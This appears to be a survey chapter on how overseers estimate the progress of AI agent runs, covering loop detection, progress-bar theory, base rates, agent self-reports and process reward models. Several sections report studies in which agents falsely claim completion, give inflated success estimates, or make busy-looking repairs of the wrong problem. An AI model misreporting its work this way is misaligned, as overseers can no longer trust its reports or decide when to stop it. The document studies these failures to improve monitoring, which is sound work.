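Only 18% of the failed runs ended promptly once they were past recovery. In another 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the wasted steps. Such repairs produce edits, test runs and commits that look like useful work in the log, which can mislead both people and models judging the run.

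The gap between activity and results also appears across whole projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

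| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (+50%) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (+30%) |

These figures imply that each release now involves about twice as many commits as before and 13 times as many lines of code. Anyone using a rule of thumb from older projects, such as "a release takes about 100 commits", would therefore judge an AI-assisted project finished when it was less than halfway through.

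Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and manage the releases. The extra commits are therefore not necessarily wasted, since some may be waiting for a reviewer. An agent working alone on one task may not face this bottleneck, so an overseer can't use the figures to decide how much to discount the commits in a single run. The figures do show that the number of commits per piece of finished software can change a great deal when the tools change. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

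### Loops, stalls and slow work

Logs are better at showing that an agent is stuck than at showing how far it has got. The clearest sign is repetition, which published rules define differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent that makes the same tool call with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns, which happened in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. It also flags consecutive pieces of reasoning that share more than 75% of their words. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop only if the agent has made the same call before, at any point in the run, and got the same result.

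The result of a call matters because useful work can be repetitive. An agent that checks every minute whether a build has finished makes the same call each time and eventually gets a different answer. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that searches agent software for loops that could run forever and has to filter out harmless ones, such as those that fetch one page of results after another. A rule that only compares calls may flag these harmless loops. The DeLoop rule does not flag any call that returns something new, but it would still flag a check on an unfinished build, so an overseer needs to allow for tools that are meant to wait.

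Chen and colleagues found that, across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. But about 40% of looping runs still succeeded, so stopping every run at its first loop would end many that would have succeeded. Harder tasks also lead to longer runs, which have more chances to loop, so loops may reflect a task's difficulty as much as they cause failure.

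Looping also depends on how much of its history the agent has. One small model looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the program replaced older parts with summaries. Chen and colleagues removed the record of the latest call from 300 such histories, and the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. If an agent starts looping right after a summary, restoring the missing record may be better than abandoning the run.

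An agent can stall without repeating itself exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing the last three outputs or file states, and watching for code changes that shrink toward zero. When either sign appears, it recommends passing the problem to someone else instead of continuing the loop. But changes also shrink when an agent is fixing the last few details, so this rule needs more evidence, such as whether the work still fails the acceptance criteria.

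The presence of error messages is a poor way to tell successful runs from failed ones. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, and 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error. The runs differed more in how the agent responded. Before the point of no return, it acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12, so an overseer might look into a repair that has taken much longer than 5 steps.

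Catching a lost run in time is still difficult. Zhao and colleagues used a model to predict, from the first part of each run, whether the run was already past recovery. Its positive predictions were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs. Giving it the task's main requirements raised that share to 28.8%. Many failures are visible only to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to deliver.

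A slow start can also be misleading, because an agent that spends a long time reading code produces no commits and may seem to have stalled. Among the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more repairs (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). These are correlations across agents, and each agent behaved much the same way on every task, so they don't prove that making an agent wait would help. They suggest that an overseer shouldn't treat a slow start as a fault.

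### What database progress bars can guarantee

People who run long database queries also want to know whether to wait or give up. Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy (2005), in *When Can We Trust Progress Estimators for SQL Queries?*, worked out what a progress bar can guarantee. They measure work by the number of times the database fetches a row, and progress as the fetches so far divided by the total the query will need. The estimator has access to the rows fetched so far and some summary statistics about the tables, but not to the rows still to be fetched. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows.

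1. A query reads a table of 1,000 customers in order and looks up each customer's invoices in a second table. It has read 900 customers, and none had any invoices.
2. The next customer has either no invoices or 9,000. The 99 after that have none.
3. If there are no invoices, the query needs 1,000 fetches in total and is 90% done. If there are 9,000, it needs 10,000 and is 9% done.
4. The summary statistics are too coarse to register a change in a single row, and the rows read so far are identical. The estimator has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer.
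5. An answer of 90% is ten times too high in one case, and 9% is ten times too low in the other. The best compromise, about 28%, is wrong by a factor of about 3.2 either way.

More generally, suppose the query has read a fraction $b$ of $N$ rows, and the next row has either no matches or $m$ matches. Progress is $b$ in the first case and $bN/(N+m)$ in the second, which approaches zero as $m$ grows. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, no estimator can guarantee anything better than "between 0% and 100%".

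Useful estimates are still possible in easier cases. The fraction of rows read correctly estimates progress on average if the rows come in random order, and it becomes accurate quickly if they all need similar amounts of work. Another estimator divides the work done by the smallest total still possible. It never understates progress and overstates it by at most a factor equal to the average number of fetches per input row, which was between 1.001 and 2.782 on 21 benchmark queries.

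A third, cautious estimator has the smallest possible worst-case error. It divides the work done by $\sqrt{LU}$, where $L$ and $U$ are the smallest and largest possible totals, so its estimate is off by a factor of at most $\sqrt{U/L}$. In a test where the most expensive row came last, it cut the largest error from 49.5 to 25.2 percentage points. But on an easy query it was about 20% off even at the end, while the simple fraction of rows was almost exact. Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove that no estimator can reliably tell, while a query is running, which kind of case it is. König, Ding and colleagues found in *A Statistical Approach Towards Robust Progress Estimation* (2012) that every available technique did poorly on a significant fraction of queries, so they used statistics to choose among them.

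This limit would apply to an agent only if the task had a definite total amount of work, two runs could look identical so far but need very different totals, and the estimator could not inspect the remaining work.

Two runs can have identical histories but different total lengths. The billing agent's next feature might take ten steps, or it might reveal a rounding error that affects all 34 features already marked complete. The log at step 600 is the same in both cases. But an overseer can often look ahead, for example by running the old and new billing services side by side, which can expose missing features before the agent reaches them. The theorem does not apply to an estimator that can do this.

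In other ways, agents are harder to predict than queries. A database has row counts for its tables, which often give an upper limit on a query's work. An agent's step budget limits how long it may run, not how much work the task needs, so the cautious estimator may have no $U$. Agents can also undo finished work, which a query never does. However, the theorem covers only guarantees that hold for all possible data. Estimates can still be right on average if past runs show that one total is much more likely than another.

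### A record of 100 similar runs

Suppose the overseer of the billing service has a record of 100 earlier runs in which the same agent rewrote similar services with the same budget of 1,000 steps.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Succeeded by step 600 | 52 |
| Abandoned by step 600 | 8 |
| Still going at step 600, later succeeded | 20 |
| Still going at step 600, never succeeded | 20 |

At the start of a new run, the chance of success is (52 + 20)/100, or 72%. Once the run reaches step 600 without finishing, the first 60 runs in the record are no longer comparable, because they had already ended by then. The relevant runs are the 40 that were still going, and 20 of those succeeded:

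$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{still going at step 600}) = \frac{20}{40} = 50\%$$

The chance of success can fall between step 1 and step 600 even if nothing goes wrong, because the easier rewrites finished early and those still going at step 600 are more often the hard ones. An overseer who still quoted 72% at step 600 would be too optimistic by 22 percentage points. One who looked only at the runs that had ended by then would be even further off, because 52 of those 60 succeeded (87%).

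The speed-based forecast from the same log was much more optimistic, putting the finish around step 706 on the original list or step 882 on the longer one. It assumes that the remaining features will each take as many steps as the ticked ones did, and that the ticks are correct. An estimate from the record needs neither assumption, but it ignores what the agent has built, so a run with 34 features ticked and a run with 10 would both get 50%.

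With 40 runs, the 50% estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The overseer could follow JS² and compare only with runs that had also ticked about 34 features by step 600. If there were only five such runs, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the closer match might not be worth the loss of data.

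## Asking the agent how far along it is

The record of past runs leaves out whatever is particular to this billing service. The agent has read the old code and the output of every test it ran, so the overseer could ask it for a self-report, which is its own statement of how far it has got or how likely it is to succeed. A self-report requires only one message and can draw on details missing from a log of steps and commits.

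An overseer can ask the agent what stage the task has reached, how likely it is to succeed, or how long the work will take. Experiments have found large errors in the answers to all three questions. The errors are not always optimistic, so applying the same adjustment to every answer can't correct them.

### What stage the task has reached

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested stage reports on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer, for example by fixing a phone connection. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: needs information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or complete.

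The researchers determined the true stage at a given message by replaying the run up to that point in a fresh environment and reading the environment's state, before looking at the agent's tag. If the replay of a phone repair shows a changed setting but a connection that is still too slow, the correct tag is "changed something but not finished", whatever the agent told the customer. Once the environment meets all the task's conditions, the correct tag is "complete". The replay can't distinguish between the two stages that come before the first change, so either tag counts as correct there.

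Of the eleven models that attempted the full set of telecom tasks, four added the tag to no more than about 10% of their messages. The table shows how often five of the others named the correct stage.

| Model | Before any change | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
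| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct about 90% of the time at the beginning and end of a task, but almost always wrong in between. Their mid-task errors mostly understated progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for an earlier stage, and the rest were for a completed task. A controller that reads "ready to act" will let the run continue, so most of these errors would not end a run early.

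Runs in which every mid-task tag was wrong were most common in repairs with several faults. After fixing one fault, the agent may have called itself ready to act on the next, and so described its next step instead of the whole task, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

The newest models are instead less accurate after completion than mid-task. GPT-6 Astra was right at all 726 mid-task messages but wrong more often than right after completion. Claude Opus 5 scored 94.7% mid-task and 63.6% after completion. Every wrong answer that these two models and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave after completion named an earlier stage. They may not count the task as complete until the customer confirms the repair. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a human, there were 42 finished checkpoints where the customer had not yet said something like "thanks" or "it works", and GPT-6 Astra reported completion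 at none of them.

In a small trial on eight tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 was right about its progress at 78% of mid-task messages, and Claude Sonnet 5 at 6%. Newer models seem much better at this, but the two models ran with different reasoning settings, which may explain part of the difference.

The billing overseer would learn little from even a perfect stage report. The correct tag has been "changed something but not finished" since the agent's first edit, and it would be the same whether one feature or 39 were done. Stage reports are mainly useful for deciding when to stop.

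### Missing reports and false ones

An agent can also fail to report at all. To study this, Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scripted scenarios called StageIF. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and notify the participants, and the agent has to report its stage after moving the meeting. In most failures, the models left the tag out or went straight to the next tool call, rather than giving the wrong tag.

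Six of the seven models in the main test did significantly worse before completion than at completion, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Stating the true stage in the prompt closed at most about a sixth of this gap, so working out the stage was not the main difficulty. Formatting can matter as much as judgment. On τ²-bench, GPT-6 Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, and the original scoring program rejected every tag. A controller with an equally strict parser would have received no reports from it. The researchers removed the wrapper before counting its tags for the table.

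A direct question can recover a missing report. When models had answered the user but left out the tag, they named the stage correctly 98% of the time if asked in a separate request. In all of these cases the agent was waiting for information, so the result may not hold for other stages. Asking did not correct false claims of completion, which the models repeated in all 820 cases.

False reports also depend on who is supposed to do the remaining work. In one experiment with nine models, the researchers stopped each scenario after the first of two steps. They then removed the tool for the second step and stated that another system would handle it. The second step was still undone, but the share of replies claiming completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. A follow-up with eight of the models tested the two changes separately, and each raised the rate of false claims.

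When the remaining work belongs to someone else, an agent may report "complete" and mean, correctly, that it has nothing left to do. But an overseer who takes this to mean the whole task is finished will be wrong. For example, if another team were responsible for the billing service's tax lines, the agent might report completion while the service still could not issue a correct invoice. It would be safer to ask separately what remains for the agent and what remains for anyone else.

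### Letting reports end the run

Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that in 13 of them, the model's output normally determines whether the agent continues. For example, the agent may stop when the model writes a completion phrase or replies without a tool call.

They compared two designs for ending a run, using eight models in a simulated environment that checked whether both steps of each task were done. In the first, the agent had to report its stage, and the run ended if it claimed completion or left the report out. In the second, the run returned to the user when the agent stopped calling tools. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks with the first design and 53.8% with the second. In the first design, missing reports ended 22.7% of runs and false completion claims ended 1.6%.

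Only the first design included instructions about reporting, so the 13-point difference can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. The difference also varied widely, from a gain of 68 points for one model to a loss of 25 for another. A narrower comparison applied two stopping rules to the same 336 recorded runs. A rule based on the agent's reports ended 114 of them correctly, and a rule based on the environment state ended 164 correctly. The runs were identical up to the stopping point, so this difference comes from the rule.

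Agents often needed more than a controller with access to the environment state. In another version of the live test, the controller checked the state and told the agent to continue if the task was unfinished. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks when the controller only told them to continue, and 81.1% when it also allowed them to fill in missing details with default values. Many of the stalled agents had been waiting for an answer that the simulated user would never give.

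### How likely the agent is to succeed

A probability of success can vary between runs at the same stage, so it may be more useful for the billing decision. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that average about 107 changed lines across four files. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run code, so it had no test results of its own.

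The second agent gave estimates before the work began, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and after the repair ended. The table shows the average estimate, followed by the AUROC.

| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeeded) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
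| After 50% of steps | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% of steps | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

Nearly all the average estimates of success were far too high. After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its repairs succeeded. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

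Seeing the finished repair did not clearly help the agents tell successes from failures. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in an ordinary review afterwards. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so those estimates may have been no better than chance.

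One repair suggests why extra information might mislead an agent. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the repair depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. After reading a plausible piece of code, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. The code had many details that the agent could approve of, but it did not show whether the setting name was right, which the agent had correctly identified as the main risk.

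### Doubts in the middle of a run

The mid-run estimates matter most to an overseer, because stopping a run at that point can still save money. They fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, so the drop would have been a poor signal for a controller deciding which runs to stop.

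For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate fell further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). At the 75% mark, the average estimate was 17%, 10 points below the true success rate. A controller that stopped every run with an estimate below 20% would have ended many runs that were going to succeed. After the work was finished, the average estimate rose to 61%. The outcome of the repairs had not changed, but the agent was now reading a finished patch instead of an unfinished series of attempts.

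The checkpoints also relied on hindsight, because the researchers needed the complete runs to know when 75% of the steps had passed. The overseer of a live run does not know how many steps there will be, so a low estimate could mean either that the run is failing or that it is still early.

Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run. But its average estimate at the 75% mark was still 45 points too high, and the sample is small. All three models are now at least a generation old, so newer ones may have smaller biases.

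### Asking for bugs instead of approval

For the last row of the table, Kaddour and colleagues prompted the agent to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. This lowered the averages by 12 to 15 points and reduced the calibration error for every model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.24. The bug search cost $0.52 per repair, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

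In one case, a patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra book identifier, but it failed. An ordinary review found that the patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and put its chance of working at 85%. The bug search traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the field before sending the response, so it put the chance at 25%.

However, the average may be lower either because the search finds real faults or because the prompt makes the model give lower numbers for everything. The lower numbers help to choose between runs only in the first case.

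In the billing record, 20 of the 40 past runs that were still going at step 600 later succeeded. If the overseer had asked the agent for an estimate in each of those runs and the answers had averaged 80%, the optimism bias would be +30 points. Subtracting 30 points from every answer removes the bias but doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. If the agent had answered 80% in all 40 runs, every corrected answer would be 50%, which the overseer already knew from the record. A prompt that lowers every answer by 30 points has the same effect.

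A prompt adds information only if it lowers the estimates for failing runs more than those for successful ones. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally, by 12 points for failed repairs and 11 for successful ones. A simple rescaling of the ordinary estimates, like that used for trained scores, gave much better calibration than the prompt did.

The reductions were less uniform for the other two models. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. Their AUROC rose accordingly, which suggests that the search found real faults. But the difference between failures and successes is not statistically significant for either model, so confirming this would require a larger test.

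Asking several models is not a substitute for this kind of test. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. They agreed mainly because all were optimistic.

### How long it will take

Estimates of duration often err the other way. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text, and asked beforehand how many seconds each would take. GPT-5's estimates were on average 7.0 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times. The other two models, both small and open, tended to underestimate, with median ratios of estimated to actual duration of 0.55 and 0.78.

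Optimism bias is negative when a model finishes sooner than it predicted. GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave estimates that would suit a person, such as a minute or two for work that took them seconds. A model learns from its training text how long tasks take people, but it has no clock during a task unless it is given one. Its speed also depends on the hardware and the network, which the prompt usually doesn't describe.

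The models could usually tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, because the durations tended to differ by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi then chose 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was faster. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two. It seems to have relied on apparent difficulty, which is a reasonable guide except when the harder-looking task requires the model to write less text.

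Two further tests support this reading. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered the median ratio from 7.8 to 3.8, mainly because the tasks took longer, which brought them closer to the human-scale estimates. Telling GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been also helped, but its estimates for individual tasks were still off by a factor of two to four.

The errors were less predictable when the models worked as agents. GPT-5 took about a minute on each of six tasks with tools, such as debugging a small project, and overestimated the time for every one by a factor of 6 to 26. GPT-4o took about ten minutes on each of four of these tasks, and had underestimated the time for three of them beforehand. When asked afterwards how long the four tasks had taken, it gave times that were only 1% to 5% of the true ones, such as 30 seconds for a ten-minute run.

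An estimate based on the task description doesn't account for retries or tools that hang, so it may be too long for a run that goes smoothly and too short for one that gets stuck. None of these tasks lasted longer than about ten minutes, so the factor of four to seven should not be used to correct an estimate for the billing service. The log already contains the elapsed time, and records of similar jobs are a better basis for predicting the time remaining.

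### Work that the agent misjudges

Some agents finish the work without reporting it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models in simulated houses on 1,000 tasks, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agents saw the house through a first-person camera, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. The researchers scored the state of the house and the report separately.

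Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. But Doubao both reached it and correctly reported success in 37.1% of tasks, while InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without making a report, mostly by continuing to move around the house. When models correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal on average. An overseer who keeps waiting for a late report will therefore usually not get one.

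The same experiment produced many false reports of success. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of them came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The model may have misjudged what it saw, or it may have reported success to end the task, and its behavior alone does not show which.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling agents when an object was out of reach or the way was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of tasks that it both completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points. On many of the other tasks, it now ran out of steps without reporting. Fewer false reports therefore don't prove better judgment, since an agent can also make fewer by not reporting at all.

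On longer tasks, an agent can believe a process is still running after it has stopped. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents up to 24 hours to improve on published machine-learning methods. One agent started a training job and checked on it for more than 55 messages, while the log kept showing the same opening line. The job had stalled, but the agent carried on as if it were running normally. Another agent made the opposite mistake when it took three empty logs as a sign of failure and canceled all three jobs after 52 minutes.

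Garikaparthi and colleagues also list overconfidence in weak hypotheses as a recurring failure. In more than 20 runs on one problem, the agents kept proposing small variations on the same approach, although the task left the method open. Their main agent, built on GPT-5, beat the supplied methods in only one of 15 runs. An agent that is improving a weak idea can truthfully report progress on its plan without getting closer to the goal.

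Wang and colleagues cite a small preregistered test in which a long-running agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but most cycles brought no measured gain.

### Training agents to report progress

Asking for progress reports can also interfere with the work. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* describes a trial on WebShop, a simulated online shop, in which the model estimated its progress before every action and then saw that estimate when choosing the action. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model, and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one run, the model assumed it had already selected a color, put its progress at 80%, and then made the wrong purchase.

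The researchers then gave the models examples of completed runs, with a progress figure assigned to each step after the outcome was known. With these examples, success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%, slightly above the level without any estimates. Examples with random figures helped less, so the figures themselves seem to have contributed, not just the extra examples.

RePro, a training method, builds on this. The agent estimates its progress at each step as it works, then estimates it again for every step once the run is over and it knows the outcome. Training rewards actions that raised the hindsight estimates, and live estimates that agree with the hindsight ones. The reward for agreement shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two estimates. If the agent reported 80% during the run and 45% in hindsight, the gap is 35 points, so it earns 65% of the maximum agreement reward for that step.

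RePro made small models better at the tasks. On WebShop, average success rose by 6 to 12 points compared with agents that received ordinary training and the same request for progress estimates. The evidence that it improved the estimates is weaker. In the ordinarily trained agents, live estimates were at most 1.9 points higher in successful runs than in failed ones. RePro's hindsight estimates differed by 6 to 32 points, but the agent made them when it already knew whether it had succeeded, so they do not show that its live estimates became any better at predicting success.

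### What self-reports are still good for

A completion claim from a cautious model is a good reason to start checking. In the τ²-bench results, GPT-6 Astra correctly claimed completion at 65 messages and made at most one false claim. The published counts imply that only about 49% to 63% of GPT-5.5's completion claims were true. It sent many more messages mid-task than after completion, so even a modest rate of false claims mid-task produced a large number of them. GPT-6 Astra's caution also makes its "not finished" reports less informative, since it still gave them at about half of the checkpoints where the task was finished. A controller can avoid waiting for a claim by checking the environment state at regular intervals. GPT-6 Astra was not tested in the missing-tool experiment, so its caution may not extend to work that somebody else is supposed to finish.

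Specific statements are more useful than percentages. When the bug search found that a later function would drop the book identifier, a programmer could have confirmed it in a minute, whatever probability came with it. The billing overseer could ask which of the 34 ticked features the agent has never tested from invoice to refund, and what it would examine first if a customer complained. The answers may be incomplete, but each gives the overseer something to run.

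If the overseer does want a probability, they should ask for it at the same point in many runs, with the same prompt, and compare the answers with the outcomes. Of the 40 past billing runs that were still going at step 600, 20 succeeded and 20 failed, which would give 400 pairs of a success and a failure. That is enough to detect a strong tendency for successes to get higher probabilities than failures, but not to distinguish an AUROC of 0.55 from 0.60. To avoid the kind of harm seen on WebShop, the overseer can ask in a copy of the conversation and keep the answer out of the agent's own history.

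## Scoring each step with a trained process reward model

An overseer with the trajectories and outcomes of many past runs can also train a separate model on them to score the current run. A process reward model (PRM) scores the intermediate steps of a trajectory, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished run. Developers build PRMs mainly to train agents and to choose between possible next actions, so an overseer needs to know what a PRM's score estimates before using it to measure progress.

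### From correct steps to useful ones

Early PRMs graded solutions to math problems, where a person can usually tell whether a step is right. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), human labelers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, using a neutral label for ambiguous steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a quicker scheme in which annotators find only the first significant error, and the steps before it are labeled correct and the later ones incorrect.

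*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with a model called the completer, which finishes the solution several times from the step being labeled. A program then checks the final answer of each of these continuations, called rollouts. *Athena* (2025) gives two ways to turn the results into a label. A soft label is the fraction of rollouts that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if any rollout does and otherwise 0. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

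Replacing human labels with rollout labels changed what the score measures, from whether a step is right to how often a particular model succeeds when continuing from it. A step with a small mistake can get a high rollout label if that model usually corrects it.

That suits agents, whose actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and can go back. Other actions look like mistakes but are necessary, such as leaving a page to log in before commenting on it.

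### Value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, has standard measures for judging such actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines them for a given policy $\pi$, which is the agent's way of choosing actions. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it continues from state $s$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then continues as usual. The advantage is the difference between them:

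$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, $V$ and $Q$ are probabilities of success. $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes them.

Suppose an agent has to post a comment on an article, and the site only accepts comments from logged-in users. The agent starts on the home page and always opens the article. In half of its runs, it then goes to the login page. In the other half, it tries to comment immediately and the site permanently blocks it. On the login page, it enters the right password 90% of the time and otherwise locks the account. After logging in, it always returns to the article, where it posts the comment correctly 80% of the time and otherwise fails the task.

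Working backward gives the values. The agent's chance of success is 0.80 once it is logged in, 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 at the login page, and 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 when it first opens the article. The table shows a successful run.

| Step | Clicks from the article afterward | $V$ before the step | $Q$ of the step | $A$ | Share of steps done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the article | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 20% |
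| 2. Go to the login page | 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 | +0.36 | 40% |
| 3. Enter the password | 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | +0.08 | 60% |
| 4. Return to the article | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 80% |
| 5. Post the comment | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 | 100% |

Step 2 takes the agent away from the article, so a measure of distance would show lost progress. Yet the step has the largest advantage in the run, because it avoids the mistake that causes half of the agent's attempts to fail. Commenting immediately would have kept the agent on the right page, but its action value is 0 and its advantage is −0.36.

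Steps 1 and 4 are as necessary as the others, but their advantage is zero because the agent always takes them. An advantage of zero doesn't mean a step was wasted. The five advantages add up to 0.64, the rise in the chance of success from 0.36 to 1, not to the amount of work in the task.

Suppose a different agent always logs in first but is otherwise the same. When it opens the article, it has also done one step of five, but its chance of success is 0.72 instead of 0.36. A value is the chance that a particular agent will succeed, so it doesn't measure how much of the work is done or how much is left.

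Some PRMs also discount rewards that arrive later, which mixes the chance of success with the time it will take. For example, *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot models, multiplies the value of a successful run by 0.99 for every remaining step. A score of 0.37 could then mean certain success about 100 steps from now, or a 37% chance of succeeding immediately.

Half of the past billing runs still going at step 600 later succeeded, so the average value at that point was 0.50. A perfect PRM would score some of those runs above 0.50 and others below, depending on what each agent had built. A score of 0.50 would mean that a run had an even chance of succeeding, not that half of its features were finished.

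### Whose chance of success

The agent that completes the rollouts can be different from the one under evaluation. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call it the prover in *Rewarding Progress* and argue that the choice of prover matters a great deal. A very strong prover can solve a problem even after a useless step, so its chance of success barely changes from step to step, and good and bad steps all have an advantage near zero. A very weak prover fails after almost any step, so advantages are again near zero. The most useful provers succeed after some steps and fail after others, and they can be weaker than the agent they help to train.

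Setlur and colleagues also explain why advantages help when a program searches through several partial solutions. A step that lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points from a promising position can have a higher $Q$ than one that raises it by 20 points from a poor position, because $Q$ combines the quality of the step with that of the position before it. Ranking by $Q$ alone can therefore keep the first step and discard the second. On mathematics problems, searching with a model trained to predict advantages was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions.

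A prover chosen to make steps look different may suit someone designing a search, but it may give an overseer a poor estimate of whether the actual agent will finish. For the billing service, the PRM should therefore learn from runs by the same agent, with the same tools and a similar budget.

### Learning from rollouts

In February 2025, Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, introduced a method called AgentPRM that works in rounds.

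1. The agent attempts many tasks, repeating each one so that the same situations come up again. The target for an action in a given state is the average discounted reward of all the runs that passed through that state and took that action.
2. A PRM learns to predict these targets.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose actions with high PRM scores while staying close to its previous behavior. The new agent then starts the next round.

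The agent has to stay close to its previous behavior because the PRM was trained only on runs by the previous agent, and the PRM's scores become less reliable as the new agent's behavior changes. For the same reason, an overseer who upgrades an agent should expect to retrain the PRM.

Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, where each run lasts at most 30 actions. Over three rounds of training, the success rate of an agent built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 64.9% on unfamiliar tasks to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. When the agent generated 16 candidate actions at every turn and took the one with the highest PRM score, it reached 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt but no training on the game, reached 76.1%.

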